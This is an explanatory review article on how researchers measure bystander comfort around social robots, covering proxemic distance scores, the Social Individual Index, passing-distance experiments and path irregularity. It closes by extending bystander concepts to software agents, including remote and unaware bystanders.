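# Measuring Bystander Comfort Around Robots and Software Agents

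## Bystanders, comfort and the kinds of measures

Social robot navigation is the study of how robots should move among people safely and in ways those people find acceptable. Many of these people are bystanders, meaning that the robot affects them although they neither use nor operate it. Researchers have developed many ways to measure bystanders' comfort, which is how at ease they feel about the robot's behaviour. Software agents (AI systems that act through computers, for example by sending messages, calling services or changing files) also have bystanders. Far less research exists on their comfort, and it is an open question how much of the robot research applies to them.

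A nurse is walking down a hospital corridor when a delivery robot comes the other way with a package for the pharmacist at the far end. The robot slows down late and passes close to his elbow. The pharmacist, who ordered the package, is the robot's user. A technician who follows the robot on a screen and can take over the steering is its operator. The nurse is a bystander, because he neither ordered the package nor steers the robot and just happened to need the corridor. *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* (Gao and Huang, 2022), a review of 177 papers, lists this situation as "passing", in which two parties head in opposite directions, usually in a hallway, and have to change course to get by.

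Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, define bystanders as people with no prior intention to engage with the robot, and stress that they have no obligation to it either. In a nine-day field study at three locations, they staged a robot getting stuck and invited passers-by to look through a pair of lenses at its request for help. In the early days of the study, most people walked past without paying the robot much attention. A measure of comfort therefore has to allow for people who have no particular feeling about the robot.

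Avoiding contact with a nurse is only part of a robot's physical safety. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025) also counts it against a robot if its behaviour leads people to injure themselves, as when a startled nurse jumps into a trolley. The paper adopts an older definition of comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress, and lists some things that reduce it, such as too little distance, cutting people off, unsuitable speed and jittery motion. Gao and Huang also count a sense of danger as discomfort. Comfort is separate from safety, since a nurse may be frightened by a robot that could not have hit him, or be comfortable reading his phone while one misses him by luck.

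Acceptance is a separate question of whether the nurse approves of having the robot in the corridor at all. The usual models of technology acceptance predict whether a person will use a device from how useful and easy to use they find it, but the nurse isn't deciding whether to use the robot. Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models* that these models fall short for unplanned and unsolicited encounters with delivery robots on the street. They also introduced the notion of existence acceptance, the passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space.

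People's ratings of comfort and acceptance can vary separately. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) asked 345 people in Germany and Japan about a cleaning robot and measured discomfort and existence acceptance on separate seven-point scales. Acceptance was slightly higher in Germany than in Japan (5.74 against 5.44, a barely statistically significant difference), while discomfort did not differ reliably (2.24 and 2.36). Their statistical model showed no direct effect of discomfort on acceptance in either country. Among the negative emotions, anger lowered acceptance in Germany and fear lowered it in Japan. The respondents had only seen a picture of the robot and read a description, so they were reacting to an imagined encounter. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a high acceptance score as evidence that people feel at ease.

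### Where the concern for bystanders came from

Research on human-robot interaction (HRI) initially focused on people who deal with robots on purpose. In *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, Scholtz (2003) remarked that robotics experts had developed most of the field's capabilities for use by other robotics experts. In 2020, four researchers at RWTH Aachen and Stanford made bystanders the subject of a workshop. *The Forgotten in HRI* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Sirkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the workshop in the proceedings of the field's main conference.

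The call for papers appears in ISPR's *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), a notice from a society for research on presence. The organisers argued that the field had relied mostly on laboratory studies and that, as robots moved out of the laboratory, researchers should explicitly include people who are near a robot by coincidence and do not seek to interact with it. They called these people "incidentally copresent persons", a term that many robotics papers now use for bystanders. All participants were to work on the example of a delivery robot, with questions about how bystanders behave, how to design for them and how to study their experience in the real world. Suggested topics included negotiating the right of way, bullying the robot and trying to steal from it.

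The workshop was due to meet in Cambridge, England, on 23 March 2020, but HRI, the host conference, cancelled the gathering because of COVID-19 and moved to video presentations and online discussions. Workshop contributions still appeared. *Towards Intuitive Verbal and Non-Verbal Communication for Incidental Robot-Human Encounters* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Hackbarth and colleagues, 2020), one of these, dealt with robots in clinic hallways, which is very nearly the nurse's situation.

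How much attention bystanders receive depends on the kind of research. *Walking with Robots* (2026), which analyses video of robots in transit spaces, notes that much of the work on robots in public now focuses on people who encounter them without using them. Two months later, Zeng and colleagues still call this group largely underexplored. They are referring to research on attitudes and acceptance, especially across cultures, where most of the data still comes from users.

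### A classification of measures

In their 2023 preprint, Francis and colleagues reported that recent reviews had found close to a hundred measures in use. They sorted the measures by where each number comes from, what it is about and how much time it covers.

Francis and colleagues use the term "surveyed measures" for measures based on a person's own response, including sensor readings as well as questionnaires. A researcher can give the nurse a questionnaire, on the spot or elsewhere, and several standard ones exist. A researcher can also use sensors to record his heart rate, the electrical properties of his skin or his facial expression. Sensor readings require more interpretation, because the nurse's pulse may be high simply because he is in a hurry.

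Other measures, called algorithmic or computed measures, are calculated from a record of what happened, without anyone's opinion of it. Many are hand-crafted, meaning that a researcher wrote the formula, such as one for the smallest distance between robot and nurse during the pass. Anyone who applies the formula to the same record gets the same result, but the formula doesn't determine what that result means for the nurse. Francis and colleagues claim objectivity only for the calculation.

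A computed measure can also be learned. Researchers collect ratings of many robot trips, train a statistical model to predict them, and then use the model to score new trips. Francis and colleagues regard this as a compromise between surveys and formulas, and wrote that no learned measure for whole tasks was yet available. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) have since built one, SN26, which scores an entire trip. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* describes how they gathered 4,427 robot trajectories, 182 of them real and the rest simulated, and turned them into videos seen from above. Raters scored each video on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", taking into account a short text about the robot's errand. The team dropped raters who skipped control questions or answered inconsistently, which left 22 people and 4,402 rated trajectories.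 These raters only watched videos, so none of them was rating a robot that had passed close to them in person.

Measures also differ in what they assess. A non-social measure assesses how well the robot does its task, such as whether the package arrived. A social measure assesses qualities such as comfort, trust or predictability. An all-encompassing measure is meant to match the overall judgment a person would make of both.

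A step-wise measure gives a score for each moment, and a task-wise measure gives one score for the whole trip. The table applies the classification to the corridor.

| Measure in the corridor | Where the number comes from | What it is about | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot reached the pharmacist | Formula | The errand (non-social) | Whole task |
| Smallest distance between robot and nurse | Formula | Social | Whole task |
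| The nurse's facial expression, second by second | Sensor | Social | Each moment |
| The nurse's answer to "How well did the robot get about?" | Questionnaire | All-encompassing | Whole task |
| A trained model's score for the trip | Learned from ratings | All-encompassing | Whole task |

Momentary scores suit a robot that has to plan its next movement, and whole-task scores suit a comparison between two robots. Combining momentary scores into a whole-task score is difficult because a simple average can hide a brief but serious failure. Suppose a robot lunges at a nurse during one second of a thirty-second trip and behaves perfectly for the rest. If a perfect second scores 1 and the lunge scores 0, the average is 0.97, even though the nurse will remember the lunge. Francis and colleagues note that some moments in a trip matter more than others, and suggest giving those periods more weight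 or tracking how the score changes over time.

### Why researchers use stand-ins for ratings

Francis and colleagues call reports from people who directly experienced the encounter the "gold standard" of evaluation. A camera can show that the robot touched nobody, but comfort is by definition a human reaction, so measuring it eventually requires finding out how people reacted. Francis and colleagues also note that a passer-by may care mostly about discomfort as the robot goes by, while the recipient of a package cares about getting it. A recipient's positive report is therefore not evidence that passers-by were comfortable.

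The paper grew out of a 2022 symposium where researchers disagreed about surveys. Many participants defended them as the gold standard, while others objected that they are difficult to get right, expensive and sometimes inappropriate. For example, researchers often switch off one component of a robot's software to see what it contributes. If that component might be what keeps the robot from hitting people, they should not collect ratings from people in its path.

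Surveys don't suit every study, even for researchers who favor them. Small studies with human participants give highly variable results that other teams may fail to reproduce. Surveying people also disrupts the encounter being studied, since a nurse who has to rate the robot every ten seconds can't walk to his ward as he normally would. People also tire of surveys, so longer questionnaires get less reliable answers and more frequent ones get fewer participants.

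Researchers use proxy measures, which are easy to compute and stand in for quantities that are hard to observe. Distance is a common proxy for comfort, and the time left before a collision is one for safety. Proxies give the same result every time, which benchmarks need, and they also work in simulation, where nobody can get hurt. But each proxy rests on an assumption about people, for example that closer is worse, and calculating the proxy cannot test that assumption. Francis and colleagues propose collecting ratings and computed scores for the same encounters on a large scale, so that researchers can check how well one predicts the other.

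### Validity and reliability

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is named after. If a hospital counts every time a robot passes within half a metre of a nurse as "discomfort", but the nurse does not mind close passes, the count lacks construct validity for him.

Ecological validity is whether a result from a controlled study holds in ordinary life. A volunteer strolling through a mock corridor may rate a robot as more comfortable to be around than a nurse late for a patient would. Gao and Huang list reduced ecological validity as a drawback of laboratory experiments, which is one reason researchers also run field studies. Participants in the 2022 symposium had seen the problem themselves. Several robots with a good record of avoiding collisions around their developers later collided with visitors. Later analysis suggested that the developers had probably learned, without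 noticing, to keep out of the robots' way, so the good record was partly due to their behavior.

Test-retest reliability is whether a survey gives stable results over time. The nurse should rate the same pass about the same this week and next. This is hard to check with robots because people get used to them. Francis and colleagues expect someone to react differently to the tenth encounter than to the hundredth, so if the nurse's answer changes, the questionnaire may be poor or he may have changed his mind. A formula always returns the same distance for the same recording, but that stability is not evidence of construct validity, so it is not a good reason to prefer a proxy to a questionnaire.

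### Bystanders of software agents

The nurse is an easy bystander to study because he is in the same place as the robot, he can see it, and a researcher can question him at the door of the ward. The people a software agent affects are often harder to reach.

A remote bystander is not in the same place as the agent, and the agent cannot see how he or she reacts. For example, someone who receives an email that an agent wrote for its user may groan and delete it, but there is no physical distance to measure and no camera on the recipient's face.

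An unaware bystander does not know that an agent has affected them. For example, an agent looking for one customer's invoice may also read another customer's records. If a researcher later asks the second customer how she felt about the agent's behaviour, she has no experience of it to report.

A never-surveyed bystander is someone nobody has asked about their comfort, often because nobody knows who they are. For example, when an agent sends a website so many requests that its pages load slowly, the other visitors wait and then leave, and nobody has a list of their names.

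These conditions often occur together. The website's visitors are remote, and they are also unaware unless somebody explains the delay to them. But each condition can occur without the other two. The recipient of the email is remote, but she may see from the signature that an agent wrote it, and the sender's company may ask her to rate it. A patient in a consulting room may be unaware that the doctor's agent is listening through a microphone and opening her file as she speaks, yet she shares the room with the agent, it picks up her reactions, and the clinic asks her in a routine questionnaire the next day how at ease she felt. The nurse in the corridor is never-surveyed, but he is neither remote nor unaware. He sees the robot, gives it an annoyed look that its camera records, and walks on to his ward, and nobody ever asks him about it.

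## Counting intrusions into personal space

The delivery robot's sensors recorded how far away the nurse was as it went by, but nobody asked him how he felt about it. Many of the scores that researchers calculate from these distance records are based on proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall coined the word, and in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) he divided the space around a person into four zones.

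| Zone | Distance from the person | What people use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 0.45 m | Embracing, whispering |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Dealings with friends and family, at arm's length |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Business, conversation with acquaintances |
| Public | Beyond 3.6 m | Speaking to an audience |

Hall based the zones on observations and interviews. Gao and Huang point out that most of his subjects were healthy business professionals from the north-eastern seaboard of the United States, and Hall thought the distances depended heavily on culture and the individual. He was also mainly describing people who were interacting. A robot on its way to the pharmacist isn't interacting with the nurse it passes, so the zones are only a hypothesis about how close is too close for a passing robot.

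### From zones to scores

A personal space violation is an event or period in which a robot is closer to a person than a set distance. The simplest score is the number of violations in a trip, often with the edge of Hall's personal zone as the set distance. This count ignores how long each violation lasts, so a robot that wavers in and out of the zone five times has five violations, while one that enters and stays for a minute has one. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) describes the Space Occupancy Index, which is calculated by checking for violations at every time step and adding them up. Its value grows with the length of the intrusion, but also with the number of readings per second.

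Other researchers measure the time directly. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) divides the time a robot spends within a minimum comfortable radius of pedestrians by the total trip time. It does not set a fixed radius, because the radius can depend on place and culture. *RESONATE* (November 2026), a testbed for service robots, still reports the percentage of time a robot spends in each of Hall's four zones.

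Francis and colleagues define space compliance as the share of the trajectory in which the nearest person is closer to the robot than a threshold distance. They call it "personal space compliance" when the threshold is 0.5 m. Taken literally, this definition makes higher compliance a worse result. Anyone comparing published values therefore has to check whether the researchers calculated the share of the trajectory inside or outside the threshold.

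Minimum distance is the closest approach in a trip. *SocNavBench* (2021), a simulation benchmark that replays recorded pedestrians, tracks the distance to the closest pedestrian and the time left before a collision throughout the trip. It leaves out distances above 10 m because people that far away hardly affect the robot, and a few very large values would raise the average and make the trip look safer than it was.

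*SoNIC* (2024) reports an intrusion time ratio, the fraction of time steps in which the robot intrudes into people's future positions. A simulator can supply those positions exactly. The paper's "social distance" is the average of the closest distances during only those steps. A robot that intrudes rarely but very closely does well on the ratio and badly on the distance.

All of these scores also depend on whether distance is measured between centres or between edges. In an experiment with a humanoid robot in Eindhoven, 80 cm between the centres of person and robot left only about 36 cm between their edges. The centre distance puts that pass in Hall's personal zone and above the 0.5 m threshold, while the edge distance puts it in the intimate zone and below the threshold.

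### The Social Individual Index

With a fixed threshold, a robot 0.1 m from the nurse and one 0.44 m from him both count as one violation. Truong and Ngo proposed a graded alternative, the Social Individual Index, in *Toward Socially Aware Robot Navigation in Dynamic and Crowded Environments* (2017), and used their new indices to evaluate a robot in a simulated shopping mall and an office-like laboratory. Rivero-Ortega, Mosquera-Maturana and colleagues (2023), in *Ring attractor bio-inspired neural network for social robot navigation*, restate the calculation. For one person it is

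SII = exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ = D / 2

For each person near the robot, the researcher calculates exp(−2d² / D²), where d is the distance between robot and person and D is the radius of personal space. The researcher chooses D, typically between 0.45 and 1.2 m. The index is the highest of these values. It would be 1 if the robot and a person were in the same spot, and it falls towards 0 as they move apart. With D = 0.8 m, the index is 0.53 at a distance of 0.45 m, 0.14 at 0.8 m and 0.01 at 1.2 m.

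When the robot is at the chosen radius, D, the index is always exp(−2), or about 0.14. *Socially reactive navigation models for mobile robots in dynamic environments* (Ribeiro and Moreno, 2023) uses 0.14 as the upper limit. Applying that limit gives the same result as a plain distance threshold, because it only checks whether the robot came closer than D. The index also depends heavily on the choice of D. A robot 0.8 m away scores 0.002 if D is 0.45 m and 0.41 if D is 1.2 m.

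Gao and Huang discuss the same kind of index under an earlier name, the Collision Index, with σ set to 0.28. Reviews typeset the formula in different ways that change the result, so a published value is hard to interpret without the exact formula. If the denominator is (2σ)², the values at 0.45, 0.8 and 1.2 m are 0.52, 0.13 and 0.01, almost the same as above. If it is 2σ², they are 0.27, 0.02 and practically zero.

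Small differences in the index are easy to overrate. Rivero-Ortega and colleagues compared their steering method with the Social Force Model, which treats people as sources of repulsion, in scenes with 10, 30 and 90 simulated pedestrians. With 10 pedestrians, their robot had a mean index of 0.246, against 0.252 for the older model, and they concluded that their method was less likely to cause discomfort. For any D in the usual range, that difference corresponds to less than a centimetre. Because the pedestrians were simulated, the researchers also could not check their conclusion against anyone's actual discomfort.

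### Two robots that the measures rank differently

Suppose two robots each make a sixty-second trip. The passing robot comes within 0.4 m of the nurse for one second. The following robot trails him at 1.1 m for thirty seconds. Both are more than 1.2 m away from him for the rest of the trip.

| Measure | Passing robot | Following robot | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of violations, 1.2 m boundary | 1 | 1 | Neither |
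| Number of violations, 0.45 m boundary | 1 | 0 | Passing |
| Violations added up over ten readings a second, 1.2 m boundary | 10 | 300 | Following |
| Share of time in the intimate zone | 1.7% | 0% | Passing |
| Share of time in the personal zone | 0% | 50% | Following |
| Minimum distance | 0.4 m | 1.1 m | Passing |
| Share of the trip under 0.5 m (personal space compliance) | 1.7% | 0% | Passing |
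| Social Individual Index, D = 0.8 m | 0.61 | 0.02 | Passing |

The passing robot scores worse than the following robot on measures that depend on the closest moment, but better on measures that add up time within 1.2 m. The index is in the first group only because researchers keep its highest value. If they summed it over every second instead, the following robot would rank worse, with a score of 0.68 against 0.61 for the passing robot.

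Someone has to decide how many seconds at 1.1 m are as bad as one second at 0.4 m, because the answer doesn't follow from the formulas. It doesn't follow from the passing experiments described next either, because they varied how near the robot came but never kept it beside someone for half a minute. Until someone runs an experiment that does, it seems safer to report both a closest-approach measure and a time measure than to pick one.

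### Experiments on passing distance

*Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots* (Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt, 2006) reported an early test of whether Hall's intimate zone applies to robots. Ten adults affiliated with a Stockholm university each walked six times down a corridor 2.5 m wide while a robot came towards them at 0.6 m/s. The robot began to move aside when it was six metres away, with a target sideways distance of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 m. The 0.4 m distance had the highest average comfort rating, 4.25 on a scale from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 5 (very comfortable).

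The researchers took this to support their hypothesis that people prefer robots to stay out of the intimate zone, but warned that ten people were too few to settle it. A bigger problem is that all three distances lie inside the intimate zone, which ends at 0.45 m, so the robot was not meant to stay out of it in any condition. If anything, the average rating of 4.25 out of 5 at 0.4 m suggests that Hall's boundary is too strict for a passing robot.

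Some participants who met the robot at the smaller settings complained that it had ignored them, and one man felt that it was "paying too much attention to him". When people kept well to the side on their own, the robot sometimes drove straight on, and they disliked that too, even though they had plenty of room. They were apparently judging whether the robot had noticed them as well as how much room it left.

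Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology later tested a wider range in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022). They had 32 people walk down a corridor while Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 m tall, drove past in the opposite direction at 0.35 m/s. The distance between the centres of the person and the robot ranged from 50 to 130 cm in steps of 10 cm, and each person rated their comfort in 36 passes on a seven-point scale. Average comfort rose from 4.12 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm. From 90 cm on, another 10 cm made no statistically significant difference. In the group's first corridor results, from 2018, comfort levelled off at about 80 cm.

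Both figures are well inside Hall's 1.2 m, so a researcher who counts every approach within 1.2 m as a violation would count passes that these participants found about as comfortable as any. The exact figures are uncertain, though, because participants probably compared each pass with the one before. Average comfort was lower when the robot came nearer from one pass to the next (5.64) than when it moved further away (6.19).

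Neggers and colleagues summarised the ratings with the curve comfort = 1 + a(1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²)), which contains the same exponential as the Social Individual Index. For the passes that came steadily nearer, the best-fitting σ was 44 cm, close to the 40 cm that the index uses when D = 0.8 m. Comparing the two formulas suggests that the index has roughly the right shape for a slow humanoid robot in a corridor, but Neggers and colleagues did not calculate the index for their participants.

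*Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2021) found that people were less comfortable when a robot passed behind them than in front. Participants stood still on marked footprints while a robot passed in front, behind, or on either side. Twenty people met Pepper at 50, 70 or 90 cm, and 21 others met an industrial vehicle at 60, 80 or 100 cm. The vehicle was wider, so the clearance was about the same. With Pepper, average comfort was 5.47 for passes in front and 4.19 for passes behind. With the vehicle, the gap was smaller, at 5.36 and 4.87. Comfort did not clearly differ between passes on the left and right.

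Some participants said they could hear the robot, and even feel the floor vibrate, but could not see where it was going. Extra distance improved comfort less when the robot passed behind them than when it passed elsewhere. The curve for Pepper passing behind levels off at about 4.9 out of 7, while the curve for passing in front reaches the top of the scale. If those curves hold beyond the 90 cm tested, no distance would make a pass behind as comfortable as a pass in front with plenty of room.

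In the second experiment in the 2022 paper, a robotic industrial vehicle approached or overtook people as they walked, at speeds from 0.35 to 1.7 m/s. The analysis covers 21 people. Higher speeds were less comfortable overall, although the slowest speed did not fit this pattern at larger distances. Neggers and colleagues suggest that participants may have disliked waiting for the slow robot to finish. Comfort averaged 4.55 when the robot overtook people and 5.51 when it came towards them. The robot overtook only at the two highest speeds, but even at those speeds, overtaking was less comfortable than an oncoming pass.

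Location trackers in the same experiment revealed a weakness of minimum distance as a measure. When the robot started on a line 60 cm from the participant's, the closest distance between them was on average almost 12 cm larger than that. Part of the difference is an artefact, since the robot sometimes failed to catch up with the person it was meant to overtake. But the extra distance was greatest at the 60 cm setting, and the researchers concluded that people actively evade a robot that is very close. A robot may therefore achieve a good minimum distance only because the person moved away from it.

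These experiments took place in laboratories and one university corridor, with people who knew they were there to judge a robot. Neggers and colleagues note that someone busy with another task might not notice a robot behind them. The results are several years old but still in use. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) cites the study of the shape of personal space, as well as a 2025 hallway study on how the curvature of a robot's passing path affects people's feelings, an effect that distance alone does not measure.

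### Lifts, conversations and people who come closer

In a small lift, the robot may have to stand 0.6 m from the nurse, inside his personal zone, for the whole ride. With D = 0.8 m, its Social Individual Index is then 0.32, more than twice the 0.14 limit. A human passenger in the same spot would produce the same numbers. A fairer test would compare the robot's distances with a baseline, such as the distances passengers keep from one another in that lift when the robot is absent.

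Measuring distance can also miss what people object to. Gao and Huang describe a robot that enters a full lift without first letting anyone out. Even if it moves smoothly and naturally, it has broken a rule that most people expect others to follow.

Conversations cause the opposite error, in which a rude movement gets a perfect score. Suppose two nurses are talking face to face, 2.6 m apart, and a robot interrupts them by driving midway between them. It stays 1.3 m from each nurse, so it commits no violation at the 1.2 m boundary, and its index is below 0.01.

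To count intrusions into a group's space, researchers use Adam Kendon's description of how people arrange themselves in conversation. The o-space is the area the group's members share, which strangers should not enter. The p-space around it is where the members stand, and the r-space separates the group from everyone else. A researcher can count a robot's entries into the o-space or the r-space, just as for an individual's zone. According to *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023), Truong and Ngo defined a Social Group Index for this purpose. Such a measure requires more than position data, because the software must first work out who is talking to whom. The software must also take account of the robot's errand, since a robot that the group has called over belongs in the p-space.

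Sometimes the person closes the distance. A curious visitor may walk up to a parked robot and lean over it, and Gao and Huang mention young children who deliberately blocked a robot's way. Every measure so far gives the same result as if the robot had driven up to the person. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) offers a way to distinguish these cases. Responsibility is an agent's share in resolving a conflict over space, and Engagement is how far its own actions made the conflict worse.

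In one of the paper's scenarios, a robot swerves just enough to avoid hitting a person called Alice. Its Responsibility is 100 per cent if only a collision counts as a conflict. It drops to 64 per cent if Alice is also entitled to about a metre of free space, because the robot still passes too close. Its Engagement is zero in both cases because it never turned towards her. This suggests that a parked robot should also have zero Engagement when a visitor walks up to it. The scores measure who caused the closeness, so Alice may be uncomfortable whatever they are.

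An approach from behind is the easiest of these cases to fix, at least in theory. Researchers can replace the circle around a person with an egg shape or an ellipse, and Truong and Ngo have a separate index for the direction of approach. But the right shape depends on what the person is doing. The Eindhoven results support leaving extra room behind someone standing still, while researchers generally assume that someone walking needs extra room in front. The zone would therefore have to change shape whenever the nurse stopped to read a notice.

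### The case for counting anyway

Like other calculated scores, distance measures are repeatable and easy to compare across teams. They are also easy to collect, since they need only the positions of the robot and the people around it, which the robot has to track anyway. Gao and Huang add that researchers cannot ethically let robots run into people to count collisions, so they have to use intrusions into a safety zone as a proxy.

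The experiments also support using distance as a proxy for comfort. Across the four Eindhoven experiments in the 2021 and 2022 papers, distance accounted for between about a quarter and a half of the variation in people's ratings. That is a large share for a single measure, although the researchers deliberately varied distance and held most other things constant.

The main objection is that a single threshold treats all people and places alike. Neggers and colleagues review earlier work showing that people can differ widely even when a robot approaches them on purpose. In one set of studies, about 40 per cent of participants accepted a robot within 45 cm, while older participants in another stopped it at 160 to 180 cm.

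Mood may also affect how much space people want. In *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions*, Bilen, Kivrak and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot that used a personal zone of 0.5 m for a happy person, 1 m for a neutral one and 1.5 m for an angry one, and showed the results to 70 people. The respondents wanted more room when angry (3.98 out of 5 for keeping other people further away than usual), but were undecided about whether a happy person would mind a closer pass. They also thought the robot should keep further from children and the elderly. They were all judging pictures and videos, and many were guessing about someone else's comfort, so the survey supports using more than one threshold better than it supports any of the three distances.

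The objection weakens the claim that distance counts are comparable, but researchers could address much of it by publishing the measured distances along with the score. Another team could then apply a threshold suited to a hospital ward or a railway platform, which is not possible with only a count of violations at 0.5 m.

Researchers seem far from a common practice for measuring intrusions. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, a December 2025 survey by Kabir and Mysorewala, reviewed more than 100 works on robots that learn to navigate by trial and error. Separation distance appeared in 30 per cent of the papers and comfort or intrusion measures in 27 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for success rate and 57 per cent for collision rate. The survey describes comfort measures as "overwhelmingly applied", which its own count does not support. Definitions also vary. The survey describes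 the intrusion time ratio as a number of time steps, whereas in *SoNIC* it is a fraction of them. Measures of group cohesion, angle of approach and lift etiquette appeared only once or twice, although they address the cases that plain distance handles worst.

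## Path irregularity and the detours people make

A robot can keep well clear of a nurse and still weave so much that the nurse can't tell which side it will pass on. Distance measures don't capture this, so researchers use path irregularity, the amount of unnecessary turning per metre travelled.

Gao and Huang credit the measure to Guzzi, Giusti and colleagues, in *Human-friendly Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, a 2013 paper on a steering method that imitates how pedestrians avoid one another. The paper's reasoning was that robots with unpredictable paths force the people around them to keep changing their own plans. It defines the measure as

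path irregularity = (total rotation − minimum rotation needed) / path length

The minimum is the rotation needed to follow the most direct path to the same targets. The result is in radians per metre, and a radian is about 57 degrees.

Suppose a robot crosses a hospital lobby to a point 10 m straight ahead. It turns 30 degrees to the left and drives halfway, turns 60 degrees back towards its destination, and on arrival turns 30 degrees to face its original direction. The direct path needs no turning, so all 120 degrees (2.09 radians) are unnecessary. The robot has driven 11.5 m, so its path irregularity is about 0.18 radians per metre.

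Subtracting the minimum turning a route requires matters on routes with corners, where even a perfect robot has to turn. A simpler measure in *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), cumulative heading changes, adds up all of the robot's turning, so the robot scores worse even for turns the building forces it to make.

Guzzi and colleagues applied their measure only to robots. In simulations and in tests with real robots 30 cm wide, irregularity rose as more robots shared the space, because they had to take longer and more winding routes. The researchers left the question of whether people would accept the robots' movements to later work.

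### Different formulas under one name

Several later papers use the angle between the robot's heading and its goal instead of the robot's rotation. *SocNavBench* averages this angle over the trip and reports it in radians. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) adds up the angle at every time step and does not divide by path length. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports unnecessary rotation per metre, but explains "rotation" as the angle between heading and goal.

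Turning differs from pointing away from the goal, since a robot can hold a wrong heading without turning. For comparison, a second robot could weave along the same route as the one in the lobby, heading 10 degrees to one side of the straight line and then 10 degrees to the other, switching after every metre of progress.

| Formula | Wide detour | Weaving |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary turning per metre | 0.18 rad/m | 0.34 rad/m |
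| Average angle between heading and goal | 0.37 rad | 0.16 rad |
| Sum of those angles, ten readings a second at 1 m/s | 43 rad | 17 rad |

The weaving robot is worse by the original formula and better by the other two. The sum also doubles if a robot drives the same path at half the speed, because the trip then has twice as many readings. This did not distort the comparisons in the 2024 paper, where every simulated trip lasted five seconds, but it would distort comparisons between trips of different durations. Values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

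### The robot's path and the person's path

Researchers can calculate path irregularity for the robot or for the people near it, and the two results measure different things. The robot's irregularity describes how smooth and readable its motion is. Gao and Huang list it as a measure of naturalness, although they add that jittery movement can make pedestrians uncomfortable. A person's irregularity is part of the inconvenience the robot caused them, along with any extra braking and lost time.

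The person's path is a better indicator of whether a robot is considerate than the robot's own path, because a robot can keep its path smooth by making others do all the swerving. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning* simulated a robot and a person approaching each other almost head-on, each heading for a point 10 m ahead. One common steering method moved the robot aside so late and so slowly that the person had to swerve sharply. Another made the robot freeze almost at once, and the person did most of the avoiding. The frozen robot would score very well on a measure of its own path, because it makes no unnecessary turns.

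Measuring acceleration and travel time can reveal burdens that measuring turning misses, such as having to brake or hurry. But it matters whose time is counted. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* adds together the travel times of the robot and all the pedestrians to reward cooperation. If a robot arrives four seconds sooner by making the nurse wait three seconds, the total falls by one second and the robot appears more cooperative.

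### The baseline problem

Some of the turning in the nurse's path may be unrelated to the robot, since he may have steered around a trolley or a colleague. To work out how much turning the robot caused, a researcher needs a baseline, the path the nurse would have taken without the robot. Nobody can observe the same walk both with and without the robot, so every baseline is an estimate.

Researchers can run trials without the robot for comparison. These trials record how real people walk, but a person may walk differently the second time because of practice or tiredness, so researchers have to vary the order of the trials. In a busy corridor, the other pedestrians also change from one trial to the next. Robot-free trials are therefore better for estimating the robot's average effect on many people's paths than its effect on one person's path during a single trip.

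A straight line to the destination is the simplest baseline, and the formulas based on the angle to the goal already use it. With this baseline, every bend counts against the robot, including those around pillars and other people. It can also hide the robot's effect. If the nurse normally walks in a curve to greet a colleague at the desk, and a robot in his way makes him go straight, his path scores better than usual. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning* uses a more careful baseline, an ideal path that avoids fixed obstacles but assumes that nobody else is present. Detours around pillars then no longer count against the robot, but detours around other people still do.

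A third option is to simulate the pedestrian. In *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024) modelled pedestrians who are drawn toward their goals and pushed away from other people and the robot. They ran each scene with and without the robot's repulsion and compared the two paths using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest rope that could join two walkers, one on each path, from start to finish if both could vary their speed but not turn back.

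The simulated results depend on how accurately the model predicts pedestrians' movements. Its predicted positions for real people walking near a robot were off by 0.59 m on average. On a simulated pavement, the four steering methods that Agrawal and colleagues compared caused deviations of between 0.69 and 0.78 m, so the differences between methods were much smaller than the model's average error. Averaging over 100 runs reduces random error, but it doesn't correct any consistent error in the model's predictions.

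The pavement results also show that a robot can cause less deviation yet delay pedestrians more. Agrawal and colleagues trained one robot to disturb people as little as possible. Pedestrians deviated least around it but took 18.7 seconds to reach their goals. Around a robot using an older planning method, they deviated slightly more (0.76 m) but took only 14.5 seconds.

*SACSoN* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to predict where a pedestrian will walk given the robot's next movements. The training data came from 75 hours of robot driving in university buildings, with more than 4,000 encounters between robots and people. *SACSoN* then used the model to train a robot to minimise "counterfactual perturbation", the difference between the pedestrian's predicted path if the robot carries out its plan and the predicted path if the robot stops where it is.

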